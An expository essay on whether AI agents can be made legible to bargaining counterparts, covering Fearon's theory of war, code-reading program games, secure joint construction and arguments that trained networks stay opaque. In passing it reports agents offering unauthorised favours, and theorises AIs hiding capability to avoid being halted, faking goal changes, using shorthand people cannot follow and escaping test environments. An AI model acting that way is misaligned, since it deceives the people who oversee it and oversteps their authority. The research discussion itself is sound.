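# AI agents designed to be legible to the parties they bargain with

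## What it means for an AI agent to be legible, and why it matters in bargaining

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision. It might book travel, write and run code, or haggle over a price for its owner. Agents increasingly deal with one another as well as with people, and sometimes they negotiate. In a negotiation, each side knows things about itself that the other would like to know. An agent's legibility is how much a counterpart can learn about its goals, abilities and future conduct by inspecting it. A counterpart here is the other party in a negotiation or dispute, whether an AI agent, a person or an organisation.

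People are not very legible to each other. A buyer can watch a seller's face and ask around about past sales, but cannot look up the lowest price the seller would take. Software can in principle be more legible, because a counterpart with a copy can run it and examine it piece by piece. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, suggest that computer systems could be far better than people at showing other agents how they work inside. If so, agents might avoid conflicts that human bargainers often cannot, such as strikes, lawsuits and wars that leave everyone worse off than a deal they could have made beforehand. Whether advanced agents will be this legible is disputed.

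### What the word covers

AI researchers use "legible" in several slightly different senses. In robotics, the term comes from Dragan and colleagues, who applied it to movement. A robot arm reaching for one of two cups moves legibly if an onlooker can tell early which cup it is heading for, even if the arm has to take a longer path. *Teammates, Am I Clear?* (2025) ties legibility to how distinctive a movement is rather than how efficient. *Explainable Agents Through Social Cues* (2020) discusses it alongside predictability, which concerns the path rather than the goal. A bargainer needs the other side to be both legible and predictable, because that side's goal and next move both matter.

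Safety researchers apply the term "legibility" to what goes on inside a system. The mathematician Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, judges an AI's legibility by how well the people who study and build such systems can understand how it represents concepts internally. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers a wider audience of deployers, users and affected outsiders, who should be able to follow an agent's planning, choice of tools and intermediate reasoning. It distinguishes legibility from auditability, which is only the possibility of reconstructing what the agent did.

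All these definitions assume a human reader. In a negotiation the reader may be another machine, and what is legible to a person may not be legible to a machine, or the reverse. Agents that work together a great deal may develop compressed signals and private shorthand, which *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists as a danger because people will find the signals harder to follow. An agent may also want only some readers to understand it, and *Human-AI Symbiosis* (2021) describes research on behaviour that friends can interpret and adversaries cannot. Whether a plan is legible also depends on the observer's model of the task, which, as *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) points out, may differ from the planner's.

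*A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (2020) denies that there is such a thing as a "legible agent". It holds that there are only agents that can, among other things, behave in ways the people around them can interpret. This is a fair objection when legibility depends on how the agent chooses to behave, since an agent that acts clearly today can act obscurely tomorrow. The objection is weaker against a design whose parts stay open to inspection regardless of what the agent wants. It is still a useful reminder that calling an agent "legible" always means it is legible to some particular party.

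Legibility is different from honesty, though the two are easily confused. Honesty concerns what an agent asserts, and an honest agent can decline to answer. A legible agent could lie constantly and deceive nobody, because its counterpart would check the lies against the agent itself. A counterpart that has only the agent's words has little evidence to judge them by. In one set of experiments in *Trilemma* (2026), AI agents acted for different employees of the same organisation. Of 180 agents, 31 offered another agent a favour, such as a review or a simple "I owe you one", usually with no explicit condition attached. None of the employees who would have had to honour these offers had authorised them. In their written reasoning, the agents also doubted each other's stated motives, and the unauthorised offers suggest they had some reason to.

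Legibility is also different from obedience. Levine uses "steerable" for an AI whose developers and users can change its behaviour in predictable ways by simple interventions. An agent might be perfectly legible and still refuse every order, but everyone would expect it to refuse. Agents that do what their owners ask, but by means nobody can follow, are probably more common. An agent's obedience does little to reassure a counterpart anyway, because the agent obeys the owner the counterpart is bargaining against.

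Finally, legibility is sometimes confused with explanation after the fact, in which a separate tool takes a model's decision and gives the reasons for it. Such a tool may well make an agent more legible, but the counterpart then has to trust the tool as well as the agent, and a good explanation of why the agent rejected one offer may not reveal what it will accept later. An inherently interpretable architecture is a model design whose parts a reader can understand without such a tool.

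### What there is to read, and how

A counterpart may want to know what an agent is trying to get and how much the agent cares about getting it. It may also want to know the agent's abilities, including how the agent would fare in a fight, and the agent's reservation value, which is the worst settlement the agent would accept rather than fight or walk away. Finally, it may want to know what the agent plans to do if the counterpart refuses, delays, or signs and then stops watching.

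An agent can be legible in some respects and not in others. Anyone who knows an agent's goals, its abilities and what it would lose by fighting can work out its reservation value, the least it would accept. But the reservation value isn't enough to work out those other facts. An agent could therefore reveal its reservation value without revealing how it would fight, and it might be willing to share only the former. Planned conduct is the hardest to establish by inspection, because the agent or its owner may change the plan before acting on it.

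The crudest way to read an agent is to treat it as a black box, asking it questions and watching its answers. This shows only how the agent behaves while it is being questioned. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) gives a reason for caution: if humans would halt an AI on learning that it was highly capable, then a highly capable AI does better by appearing less capable. A counterpart with more access could read the agent's source code or, for a trained network, its weights, the numbers that determine what the network computes. The best option for the counterpart would be a design that it can understand directly.

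Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, put these degrees of access on one scale. In their model, each player submits a program to play a game on its behalf. Each program receives a belief about the counterpart's program, which assigns a probability to each program the counterpart might have submitted. They write τ(π) for the belief that results when the counterpart has submitted program π. Under full transparency, τ(π) puts all its weight on π. With no transparency, τ is constant, so the belief is the same whatever the counterpart submitted. Black-box questioning falls between these extremes, as does knowing only that the counterpart belongs to a certain family of models. This scale cleanly measures how much information reaches the reader, but with today's AI systems the reader can use much less information than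 it receives.

The gap exists because nobody writes a trained network's decision rules. Developers choose an arrangement of simple arithmetic units, and a training procedure then adjusts the weights connecting them, over a vast number of examples, to produce better scores. Goldstein observes in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that the system's plans emerge from this optimisation and that no designer has coded them. Someone with every weight can repeat every calculation and still not find a line that sets the lowest acceptable offer, because that limit depends on a great many weights, which also affect other behaviour. Levine says that even the engineers often cannot follow a model's thinking except by reading its chain of thought, the text it produces while working through a problem. Investigators of the July 2026 attack by AI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, relied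 on such transcripts. This source is precarious because newer models can increasingly reason without writing anything down. An opaque agent, then, is one whose inner workings a counterpart cannot read, and at present its makers may well be unable to read them either.

### Why rational parties fight

The case for caring about any of this in a negotiation rests largely on a theory of war. The political scientist Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, starts from the fact that war is costly and both sides know it. However the fighting ends, both would have done better to agree on that same result at the start and keep what the fighting consumed. So why did they not? Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, raises the same puzzle for artificial general intelligences, AI systems with broadly human abilities or better, and defines costly conflict as an outcome that all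 the agents involved like less than some other outcome. (This leaves out fights that the agents themselves do not mind and only the bystanders do.)

Fighting is puzzling because some settlement would leave both sides better off. Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 1. If they fight, A wins with probability p, and A loses c_A and B loses c_B whoever wins. A can expect p − c_A from a fight and B can expect 1 − p − c_B, so both prefer any settlement that gives A a share between p − c_A and p + c_B. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. Its width is c_A + c_B, so the more a fight would destroy, the more room there is for a deal. In his illustration, two parties dispute $100, a fight costs each of them $20, and each has an even chance of winning. Each can expect $30 from a fight, so both do better with any split that gives each of them at least $31.

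The result needs a few assumptions, including that the parties do not enjoy gambling and that the prize is divisible. Fearon takes seriously the problem of indivisible prizes, such as a throne that only one prince can hold. But he does not find it a very convincing cause of war, because parties can usually add money, bring in another issue or draw lots. He notes that Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. He is more critical of the common explanation that both sides expected to gain from fighting, because even if they did, a deal would have gained them more.

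In Fearon's view, two mechanisms remain. One combines private information, meaning facts about an agent's strength, costs or aims that its counterpart does not know, with a motive to misrepresent those facts. Suppose each side in the $100 dispute feels certain of victory. Each then values a fight at $80, and no split of $100 can satisfy both. Ignorance alone does not explain this, because without a motive to misrepresent, the two sides could share what they know and correct their estimates.

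His example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his side about even odds if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces and knew how far its own army had improved. Japan could not just tell the Russians this, because they had no reason to believe it, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning less likely.

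Goldstein expects this problem to be worse between humans and AI systems. Nobody knows how to convert a score on a multiple-choice test into a chance of victory, and there have been no earlier wars between the two to judge from. He adds that even if both sides could inspect everything, they might analyse the same data differently and reach different odds.

### A prize of 100

A small example shows the role of private information. A and B dispute a prize of 100, and fighting costs each of them 10. Only B knows whether it is strong or weak. A wins a fight 40% of the time if B is strong and 80% of the time if B is weak. A makes one final offer, and B either accepts it or fights.

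A strong B expects 60% of 100 from a fight, minus the cost of 10, so it accepts any offer of 50 or more. A weak B expects 20 minus the same cost, so it accepts 10 or more. A expects 30 from fighting a strong B and 70 from fighting a weak one.

Suppose A cannot tell which B it faces and thinks the two equally likely. If A offers 50, B accepts in either case and A keeps 50. If A offers 10, a weak B accepts and A keeps 90, while a strong B fights and A can expect 30. The low offer is better for A because it yields 60 on average, even though A knows that half the time it will lead to a fight in which the two lose 20 between them. This happens even though both parties are rational and neither values fighting for its own sake. Fearon finds the same trade-off in a more general model, in which a larger demand brings a larger risk of war and a rational party will often accept some of that risk.

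If A can read B, it offers 50 to a strong B and 10 to a weak one. Either type accepts, so A keeps 50 with a strong B and 90 with a weak one, an average of 70.

| | Strong B gets | Weak B gets | A gets on average | Chance of a fight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cannot read B and offers 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | none |
| A cannot read B and offers 10 | 50 (by fighting) | 10 | 60 | one half |
| A can read B | 50 | 10 | 70 | none |

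Because A can read B, they avoid the waste, which was 10 on average (a loss of 20, half the time), and A keeps all of the saving. Neither type of B is better off than when A was guessing and offering 10, because A makes the final offer and can push B down to its reservation value. If B made the final offer, with everything equally in the open, a strong B would keep 70 and a weak B 30. Legibility prevents the fight, but how the saving is divided depends on other things, such as who makes the final offer.

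The result also depends on how likely B is to be strong. If that chance is q, the low offer earns A 90 − 60q on average, which is more than 50 only when q is below two thirds. Above that, A offers 50 to every B, so there is no fight that legibility could prevent.

A learns nothing if B simply says that it is strong, because a weak B would say the same in order to collect 50 instead of 10. Fearon finds that this holds for all announcements that don't themselves change what either side gets, provided A does not choose its demand at random. A makes the same demand whatever B says, and the risk of war does not change. In July 1914 German leaders heard from St Petersburg that Russia would not tolerate an attack on Serbia, but they discounted the warning, and their foreign secretary expected "some blustering".

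B can do better with a signal that a weak B would not dare to send, such as mobilising an army, but such a signal usually works by creating a real danger of war. Inspection would let B prove its strength without mobilising, if A could trust what it saw and B were willing to let A look.

### Knowing everything and still fighting

In Fearon's other mechanism, two parties who know everything about each other can still fail to settle, because both can see that one of them would have reason to break the deal later. He gives the example of two gunslingers in a place with no sheriff. Each would prefer a quiet life to a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. So neither can make a credible commitment, which is a promise or threat that the other has good reason to believe.

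A large enough advantage in striking first has this effect. Let p_f be A's chance of winning if it attacks and p_s its chance if it has to defend. No settlement is self-enforcing once p_f − p_s exceeds c_A + c_B, which is 20 percentage points in the example.

A shift in power can do it as well. Suppose that the prize of 100 is up for division again in every period, and that whoever wins a fight keeps the whole of it from then on. A's chance of winning is p₁ now and will be p₂, which is higher, from the next period onwards. A cannot bind itself not to use its new strength. Even if A concedes everything for the present, B does better to fight at once whenever

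δp₂ − p₁ > c_B(1 − δ)²,

where δ is the value today of a unit that arrives next period. Take δ as 0.9 and B's cost, paid once, as 10. A strong B that expects A's chances to rise from 40% to 45% should then attack straight away. The rise looks trivial, but B would live with it for good, and it pays the cost of the war only once. B need not fear that A will attack it later on. What it fears is the peace that it would have to accept.

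Goldstein thinks this problem is especially severe between humans and AI systems because the systems keep improving, sometimes in jumps, which gives the parties reason to revise any bargain they make today. Legibility would help only if it covered how the system will act later, since the parties in Fearon's model already understand each other's present goals and strength perfectly and still fight. If B could verify by inspection that A will keep the deal once A is stronger, and that neither A nor anyone else will alter A in the meantime, then A would have made the promise that Fearon's states cannot make. Theorists study a simple version of this in program games, where each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before acting.

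### Where researchers part

One view is that capable agents will design or rebuild themselves to be legible, because others will trust an agent they can read, and it will avoid damaging conflict. Another is that learned agents will stay opaque to one another, since nobody can yet read a trained network well enough and an agent designed to be legible may lose to one designed for performance. A third is that strategy matters more than engineering, and that agents will choose to be opaque when conflict threatens, even if they could make themselves legible.

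Much of this depends on questions that can be studied by argument and sometimes by experiment. Do agents that can read each other cooperate? How much capability does a legible architecture give up, and could an opaque agent avoid that loss by building a legible successor, a new agent that keeps its aims and that others can inspect? An agent that is willing to be inspected still has to convince its counterpart that the program it shows is the one that will act. Some agents may not be willing. In the example, when B is likely enough to be strong, A offers 50 whether B is strong or weak, so a weak B gains a lot from A not knowing its type. It is not obvious why a weak B would then agree to an inspection, or what A would conclude if it refused.

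## The view that capable AI agents will make themselves legible

Suppose agent A would gain from a deal with agent B, but B will agree only if it knows what program A runs. Sending B a copy of the code would not prove this, since A could send one program and run another. In *How could AIs see each other's source code?*, a user of the forum LessWrong asked how a system could prove what code it is running now and what code it will run in future. One reply was that what code a system is running is a fact about the physical world, so B might attach a debugger to A's processor and read out the memory. But if A is a trained network, B could not interpret what it found. People who expect capable agents to become legible propose a less direct method that does not require B to read A.

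### A replacement that both sides watch being made

Tim Freeman proposed this answer, and the computer engineer Wei Dai reported it in 2009. A agrees to let a new agent, A′, replace it. The two parties settle on the source code that A′ will run and monitor the manufacture of A′ together, so that each can see that A′ runs that code. Then A hands everything it controls to A′ and shuts down.

If A built A′ alone, B would again be relying on A's word. If A kept running and held on to some of its resources, it could use them to break any promise A′ had made. A and B can also negotiate the code of A′. A can insist that A′ keep A's goals, and B can insist on a clause that binds A′ to their deal. A′ is then a legible successor, and A loses only its own continued operation, which the procedure assumes it does not mind losing.

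This procedure appeals to an opaque agent A because B has to understand only A′, not A's own weights. But the procedure requires a readable program good enough to justify giving it A's resources, and each side must catch anything the other slips in during construction.

Dai changed one step so that B also shuts down and gives its resources to A′, which now runs code that A and B have agreed on and acts for both. He called the underlying technique secure joint construction.

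Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, had already given a reason to want such a merger by comparing two AIs with two companies that want to work together. If the companies trade, they have to haggle and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other does not. If they merge, they avoid some of these problems but take on agency costs, the standing expense of getting managers and staff to serve the owners' interests. Two AIs could avoid that expense by building a third AI to maximise a weighted average of their utility functions, which assign each outcome a number for how much the agent values it, and transferring all their information and property to it. They would need to check the new AI only once, during construction, and Dai thought this much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running.

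The blogger Scott Alexander later gave an example in which one superintelligence wants to turn the universe into paperclips and another wants to turn it into thumbtacks. Both know that the first would have a 60% chance of winning a war. Rather than fight, they rewrite themselves as a single system that values paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix. Writers on LessWrong call such an arrangement a values handshake. Unlike two systems that split the universe by treaty, the merged system can use each resource for whatever it suits best without trading, and it presents a united front to outsiders.

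A completed handshake deals with the commitment problem in Fearon's theory of war as well as the information problem, because neither party then grows stronger at the other's expense.

Dai suspected that any society of AIs would keep merging until only one was left. Minds that cannot merge might each modify themselves to pursue a common goal, with a trusted third party to verify the change. He noted that this second process might stop with two blocs remaining, because no third party would be left to verify the change.

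### Which agreements would hold

In 2009, many people who thought about dealings between AIs instead assumed that the AIs have common knowledge of each other's source code, meaning that each knows the other's code, knows that the other knows its own, and so on. Dai conjectured that merging and common knowledge of code make exactly the same agreements possible. He reasoned that agents that could read each other's code would probably all rewrite themselves to run one shared decision procedure, which would in effect make them a single machine spread over several places.

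Two commenters on his post, writing as Benja and cousin_it, formalized the conjecture by defining two versions of any finite two-player game. The code-reading version is a program game, in which the players submit programs that choose their moves. In the merger version, each player names a joint plan for both players and a fallback strategy for itself. If the two plans match, the players carry out that plan; otherwise, each uses its fallback.

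The commenters compared the equilibria of the two versions, an equilibrium being a pair of choices from which neither player gains by departing alone. They concluded that a plan is available in equilibrium, in either version, exactly when

u₁ ≥ v₁ and u₂ ≥ v₂,

where uᵢ is player i's average payoff under the plan and vᵢ is its security level, the most it can guarantee itself on average whatever the other player does.

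A plan that gives a player an average payoff below its security level can't be an equilibrium, because that player would abandon the plan and play safe. To prove the converse, suppose each player in the merger version names the plan and chooses a fallback that holds the other player down to its security level. Anyone who then names a different plan gets no more than that level. In the code-reading version, each player submits a program that follows the plan if the other program is compatible and otherwise plays the same fallback.

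Randomness complicated the proof, because some plans need a shared lottery, for example to decide who gets the better of two outcomes. For the code-reading version, Benja had each player attach a number between 0 and n − 1 to its program. The programs add the two numbers, divide by n and use the remainder as the result of the draw. If one player picks its number uniformly at random, every remainder is equally likely whatever the other picks, so neither can rig the lottery. Dai noticed that this fails if one player sees the other's number before choosing its own, and that the players would then need some cryptographic protection. The merger version originally had no way to run a shared lottery, so the commenters changed it to let the players name a probability distribution over joint plans.

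The Prisoner's Dilemma shows how much the result permits. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) uses a version in which two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so without a binding agreement both end up with 1. The security level is also 1, since a player that defects can never get less. Mutual cooperation gives each player more than that, so players who can merge or read each other's code can achieve it.

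The same is true of a lottery in which A defects while B cooperates two times out of three, and both cooperate otherwise. That gives A an average of about 3.67 and B an average of 1, which is what B would have had with no agreement. Dai accepted that his proposal did not settle who gets what. He wanted to remove the need for courts to enforce agreements, and treated bargaining over the terms as a separate problem.

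The agents must also settle who hands over its resources first. When cousin_it asked for a model simple enough to program, Dai imagined a construction service that accepts a program from each player and builds one machine for each distinct program. Each player can then transfer its resources to the machine, which makes that player's moves from then on. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players submit the same program, which cooperates if both have transferred and defects if either has not. A player that holds back faces a machine that defects, so it gets at most 1 instead of 3. More generally, A′ could behave as A would have if B fails to transfer, and as B would have if A fails to, so that neither is worse off for having transferred.

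All of this takes the technology for granted, as Dai acknowledged. One version of the proof assumes that the players can inspect programs perfectly, and the other that they can build an agreed machine perfectly. The proof shows that if they could do either, they could make a deal hold without a court, a reputation or a long future together.

### The argument from competition

Nothing so far shows that agents would become legible. In 2019 Dai argued that selection would make them so. He expected AIs to coordinate more easily and on a larger scale than people can, for example by merging, and he considered this ability an important part of what makes an AI competitive. A design that lacked it would be at a disadvantage, however good it was at everything else. He also thought humans might be left out of this coordination.

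An obvious objection is that advanced AIs may have no utility function that anyone can write down. What they value may be buried somewhere in a neural network. Dai answered that the agents would not have to write it down. They would only have to isolate the parts of their networks that encode it, and a merged agent could then optimise a weighted average of the outputs of those parts. (To agree on the weights, he conceded, they would probably have to look inside the parts too.)

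But the parts that encode an agent's goals may be so entangled with the rest of the network that nobody can separate them, and the problem may get worse as the agent gets smarter. In that case, Dai said, he saw no reason to doubt that there would be other AIs that were nearly as intelligent and had cleanly separable goals. These AIs could merge and coordinate better, so they would outcompete the AIs that could not merge.

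Dai's argument depends mostly on the word "nearly". A separable design wins if it gains more from merging than it loses in capability by being separable, and Dai estimated neither amount. If clean separation reduces performance by a few per cent, his argument looks strong, at least where coordination matters. If it halves performance, a tangled agent might do better on its own than the separable ones do together.

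Dai also made a broader version of the argument that does not mention utility functions. Biological evolution has tried only a small fraction of the possible designs for a mind, and AI designers, or some evolutionary process among AIs, will eventually be able to search many more. Some of these minds are bound to be far better at coordinating than humans are. Since coordination brings a competitive advantage, designers will look for such minds and selection will favour them.

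A critic replied that evolution has not filled the world with cooperators, although organisms that never fought over resources would seem to have an advantage. Genes are selfish, and an organism does better still if it takes the benefits of cooperation without contributing. Dai answered that he meant cooperation with a mechanism for making sure it is mutual, not unconditional cooperation. Free riders cannot exploit agents that give nothing until they have seen the other side's code, so this meets the objection, but only if such a mechanism exists and takes few enough resources to be practical. The argument from selection therefore depends on something like Freeman's procedure.

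One commenter thought the main obstacle to human cooperation was deciding how to split the gains, and saw no special reason why AIs would find that easier. Dai thought enforcement was usually the bigger obstacle. Suppose everyone knows that country A would have a 90% chance of conquering country B in a war that would cost each of them $1 trillion. They could avoid that cost by rolling a ten-sided die that gives A the same 90% chance of taking B. But if A loses the roll and nothing binds it to the result, it can go to war anyway, which raises B's overall chance of being conquered to 99%. B would therefore be foolish to agree to the roll. Fearon's lotteries for indivisible prizes have the same weakness, which joint construction would remove.

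Others doubted that AIs would find it easy to enforce agreements. A program that can copy itself anywhere may be able to break a promise and disappear more easily than a person, whose body makes it hard to hide from the government. AIs may also differ from one another far more than people do, which would make it harder for them to predict each other. Dai again responded that designers can search for minds that avoid these problems. This is a reasonable claim about what will eventually be possible, but Dai did not say when, and agents could do a lot of damage to each other before the search succeeds.

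### Agents that change what they want

James Miller, Roman Yampolskiy and Olle Häggström reach a related prediction by considering one agent among others. An agent normally has a strong reason to keep its goals. A machine that wants paperclips will judge a switch to wanting thumbtacks by how many paperclips would result, which will usually be fewer. The exception is when others treat the agent according to what it wants.

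Suppose the machine promises Alice a reward if she is nice to it. Once she has been nice, giving her the reward would only waste resources that could go into paperclips. Alice foresees this, so she is mean. If the machine could rewrite its goals so that breaking its word became very unpleasant to it, and could show Alice that it had done so, she would be nice and it would end up with more paperclips. Merely resolving to give her the reward would not work, because Alice responds to what the machine wants and can tell that it still wants to keep the reward.

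An agent would usually do this only if it expects the change to serve its old goals, it cares how others treat it, and others can observe its goals at least in part. The last condition gives the agent a reason to make itself more legible. It could rewrite its code so that its goals are easier to find, or choose goals that others can easily verify. A group of agents that wanted to keep the rest of their programming secret could all let a program read their code and report only their utility functions. The three authors expect many kinds of agent, whatever they ultimately want, to try to make such changes credible.

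They also think that just having the option to become trustworthy puts pressure on agents to take it. They imagine a spell that visibly forces whoever casts it to tell the truth. If everyone on a first date or in a business negotiation could cast it, a person who declined would look worse than if the spell didn't exist.

The same authors give several reasons why agents might not make themselves legible. An agent that quickly became the most powerful would not need to please anyone. An agent would often do better by faking a change to its goals, or by hiding a mechanism that later restores the old ones, than by really changing them, so others will trust any apparent change less. Visible goals also don't always lead to peace. If two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing, one that has rewritten itself to refuse less than $80 will probably get $80, but if both have done this,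 they get nothing.

Honesty can also leave an agent worse off. Suppose an agent defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker leaves a strong castle alone and destroys a weak one, and if it cannot tell which it faces, it only raids the surrounding fields. An agent known to be able to lie cannot convince the attacker of anything, so it always suffers the raid. An agent that cannot lie will announce a strong castle, so its silence reveals a weak one. If the agent loses r in a raid and D when the castle is destroyed, the honest agent loses D/2 on average and the agent that can lie loses r. The agent is therefore better off able to lie whenever r is less than D/2. Like the weak B in the earlier example, it benefits from the other side's uncertainty.

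Competition has a harsher effect in the scenario described by Miller and his co-authors than in Dai's account. They imagine many agents with the same technology, all close to the edge of survival and unable to agree to compete less. Every day, each agent meets another at random and plays something like a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which the two can rely on each other to cooperate only if their visible goals commit them to it. Let p be the share of an agent's goals that it devotes to winning over others. If a higher p brings in more resources, agents with a low p die out and p approaches one among the survivors, which are excellent partners but retain almost none of their original goals. In a merger, by contrast, each side puts less weight on its own aims only because the other side takes those aims on. Miller and his co-authors present this near-total loss of original goals as a possibility rather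 than a forecast, and their conditions for it are extreme.

Anni Leskelä, in *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, has serious doubts about this view but sees some force in it. She considers it plausible that advanced systems will be as messy inside as human brains. But she allows that they might understand the foundations of intelligence better than human researchers do, and that the prospect of more gains from trade might lead them to rebuild themselves to be more transparent. Early systems would then be poor at making commitments despite being superhuman in other ways, while their successors would be good at it. The prediction that agents will be legible might therefore hold only for systems that come after the first ones to matter.

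Leskelä also describes a use of joint construction that would leave the original agents opaque. Several agents of similar ability could together build a much more capable system solely to judge whether each of them intends to keep its promises. Since all of them watch the construction, each can be fairly confident that no other has secretly biased the result. This arbitrator would require a lot of resources because it has to remain much more capable than the agents it judges, and the deals it makes possible have to be worth more than the resources needed to run it.

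### What cooperative AI researchers propose

The field of cooperative AI studies how to get AI systems to cooperate with one another and with people. Its researchers want to know what agents could achieve if they were legible, but mostly don't predict that agents will become so.

Conitzer and Oesterheld begin with a case in which two agents would gain a great deal from a binding agreement. Each provides part of a service and chooses that part's quality, from 0 to 7. The service is only as good as its worse part. Both agents care almost entirely about the quality of the service, but the one that chooses the lower quality gets a small bonus, shared if they tie. If both choose 7, each gets 9. Yet each would do slightly better by going one lower than the other, and the only equilibrium is for both to choose 0 and get 2, even though both have nearly the right goals.

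Their proposals range from familiar remedies, such as playing the same game repeatedly, to some that would be far-fetched for people. In one example, AI systems manage two charitable funds with $10,000 each. Both funds value work against global warming at 2 units per dollar, but each values cleaning its own town's streets at 3, so if they act independently, both clean streets. Each would prefer that both give to the climate, since a dollar from each fund would then be worth 4 units to it instead of 3. If both systems are open source, perhaps because donors demand it, each can make its gift depend on what it reads in the other's code.

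In this example, the legibility already exists for reasons unrelated to bargaining, and the research is about its effects. The same is true of most of what Conitzer and Oesterheld say about reading code. They show that reading code makes new cooperative equilibria possible, then point out that the theory leaves the reasoning to the people who submit the programs. How an agent could learn by itself to use another agent's legibility remains an open problem. Standard learning algorithms tend to settle on mutual defection even in program games, which is a reason to doubt that legible agents will start cooperating automatically.

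Their proposal for disarmament comes closer to designing agents to be legible. Before a high-stakes game played only once, the players take turns giving up some of their options, and each checks that the other has done so before taking its next step. For software, this could mean committing lines of code one at a time, each ruling out certain strategies. It is a gradual alternative to Freeman's wholesale replacement, and a player can stop as soon as the other fails to follow. A suitable sequence of steps does not always exist, and working out whether one does is computationally hard in general.

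The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Information Asymmetries and Transparency*, which describes one of its funding areas, contains the same mixture. Part of it concerns effects, such as how access to an agent's source code, or the ability to predict the agent from outside, can help people understand and control how far it cooperates. The foundation would also fund work that builds something, such as methods for agents to reveal private information on certain conditions and prove that it is true. It will fund work on secure communication only if the methods allow cooperation that agents would otherwise refuse because they were reluctant to reveal what they know. An agent could use such a method to prove one fact about itself while the rest of its workings remained unreadable, so developing these methods would not require the agent to have a legible architecture.

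## The view that learned agents will stay opaque to one another

Dai's argument from competition assumes that somebody can build a capable agent whose goals are easy to find. Anni Leskelä questioned this assumption in *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, posted to LessWrong in December 2020. The Center on Long-Term Risk, the research group where she worked, carries a nearly identical version, *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*. Both concern a world where no AI system has a decisive advantage over the others and no outside authority can enforce the law on all of them.

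In Leskelä's account, early writers on AI safety often expected researchers to discover the basic principles of thought and build advanced systems from them. Such a system might be compact, with its goals stated in a formula, and another system of similar intelligence could read it. When these writers imagined AIs checking each other's source code, they often meant this kind of mutual understanding.

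By 2020, progress in AI came mostly from training large networks in ever more complex environments, and much less from understanding how thinking works. Leskelä thinks that if the same methods produce superhuman systems, those systems may be no more legible to each other than people are. The leading systems of 2026 are still large trained networks, so her premise has held so far. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well*, a question posted to LessWrong in 2023, compares AIs reading each other's source code to people trying to coordinate by looking at each other's MRI scans.

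*AGI will have learnt reward models* (2022) argues that even an agent's goals could not be a formula that someone wrote down. AIXI, a theoretical agent, ranks every possible course of action with a utility function and takes the best. This design requires a function that can consistently score any state of the world. The essay argues that building such a function by hand is incredibly difficult or impossible for a complex goal in a complex environment. An agent would have to learn its goals instead, and a neural network would store them in its weights with everything else it learned.

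### Minds less alike than people's

People regularly make deals even though their brains are opaque too. Leskelä points out that humans share an evolutionary history that adapted them strongly to living and working together. AI systems produced by different training methods and conditions would lack this adaptation and would probably differ from one another much more than people do. Humans might therefore be better at honesty and credibility than AI systems that surpass them at most other things. She credits this point to conversations with Richard Ngo in 2019.

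One reader of *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* thought that signals between very different minds could mean almost anything. Agents might, for instance, come to treat constant lying about small matters as a sign that they intend to be honest about large ones. Such a convention could sustain itself once everyone knew it, but a newcomer would have no way to guess it.

The argument is weaker if the agents are closely related. A reply to *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* notes that if AI advances very fast, the agents that matter could be close branches of a single system. Two agents that run on the same model have more to go on in predicting each other than any two people do. The person who asked the question answered that even near-copies would not find cooperation trivial, and that most would probably end up working for whichever group of humans created them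 or worked with them most closely. Copies with rival owners would still have conflicting interests, even though their similarity would help them predict each other.

### The worm with 302 neurons

Leskelä doubts that high intelligence would be enough for an agent to read an opaque one, because humans have had so little success with the far simpler nervous systems of much less intelligent animals. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and researchers have mapped how they connect, but she wrote in 2020 that they still did not understand most of its workings after years of trying to emulate it. No one could use a snapshot of a salamander's brain to predict the animal's next action, let alone its motives an hour later.

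A reader objected that researchers knew the worm's wiring but not the strengths of its connections, which are the equivalent of a network's weights. Nobody can run a network without its weights. A counterpart with a copy of an AI agent has every weight and can run the agent as often as it likes, so the worm is a poor guide to what that counterpart could learn. Leskelä's conclusion may still be right, but the evidence for it has to come from attempts to read artificial networks whose weights are known.

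Another reader suggested that each of two opaque agents could put its copy of the other into invented situations, such as a good opportunity to betray its partner, and watch what the copy does. Neither agent would have to understand the other's internal workings. But *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* warns that AIs will find it hard to confine another AI to a test environment, for the same reasons that humans will. The test also covers only the situations that the tester thinks of.

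A third reader expected very large networks to be able to check each other's commitments, because scrutinising such a network may be easier than hiding intentions inside it. Leskelä agrees that a lot depends on how difficult careful concealment is compared with detecting it. Neither she nor the reader had measurements of either difficulty, and the balance could change as concealment and detection improve.

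### Reading one part at a time

If an agent is too complicated to examine as a whole, a counterpart might examine it in pieces. The agent could use separate modules for different situations, each with a history that others can trace. Leskelä thinks the parts of an effective agent's reasoning probably depend on each other too much for anyone to judge one part alone and be sure that the verdict holds in every context. Leskelä also notes that an agent could use a trustworthy part in an untrustworthy way.

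Suppose two agents are negotiating compensation for a damaged ship, and the owner's agent contains a module that estimates repair costs. The other side tests the module and finds it accurate. The owner's agent can still give the module a false list of damage, or consult it only when the answer is likely to be high. To rule this out, the other side would have to examine whatever controls the module, which may be most of the agent. Leskelä notes that human brains are probably quite modular too, and that this has not made people transparent.

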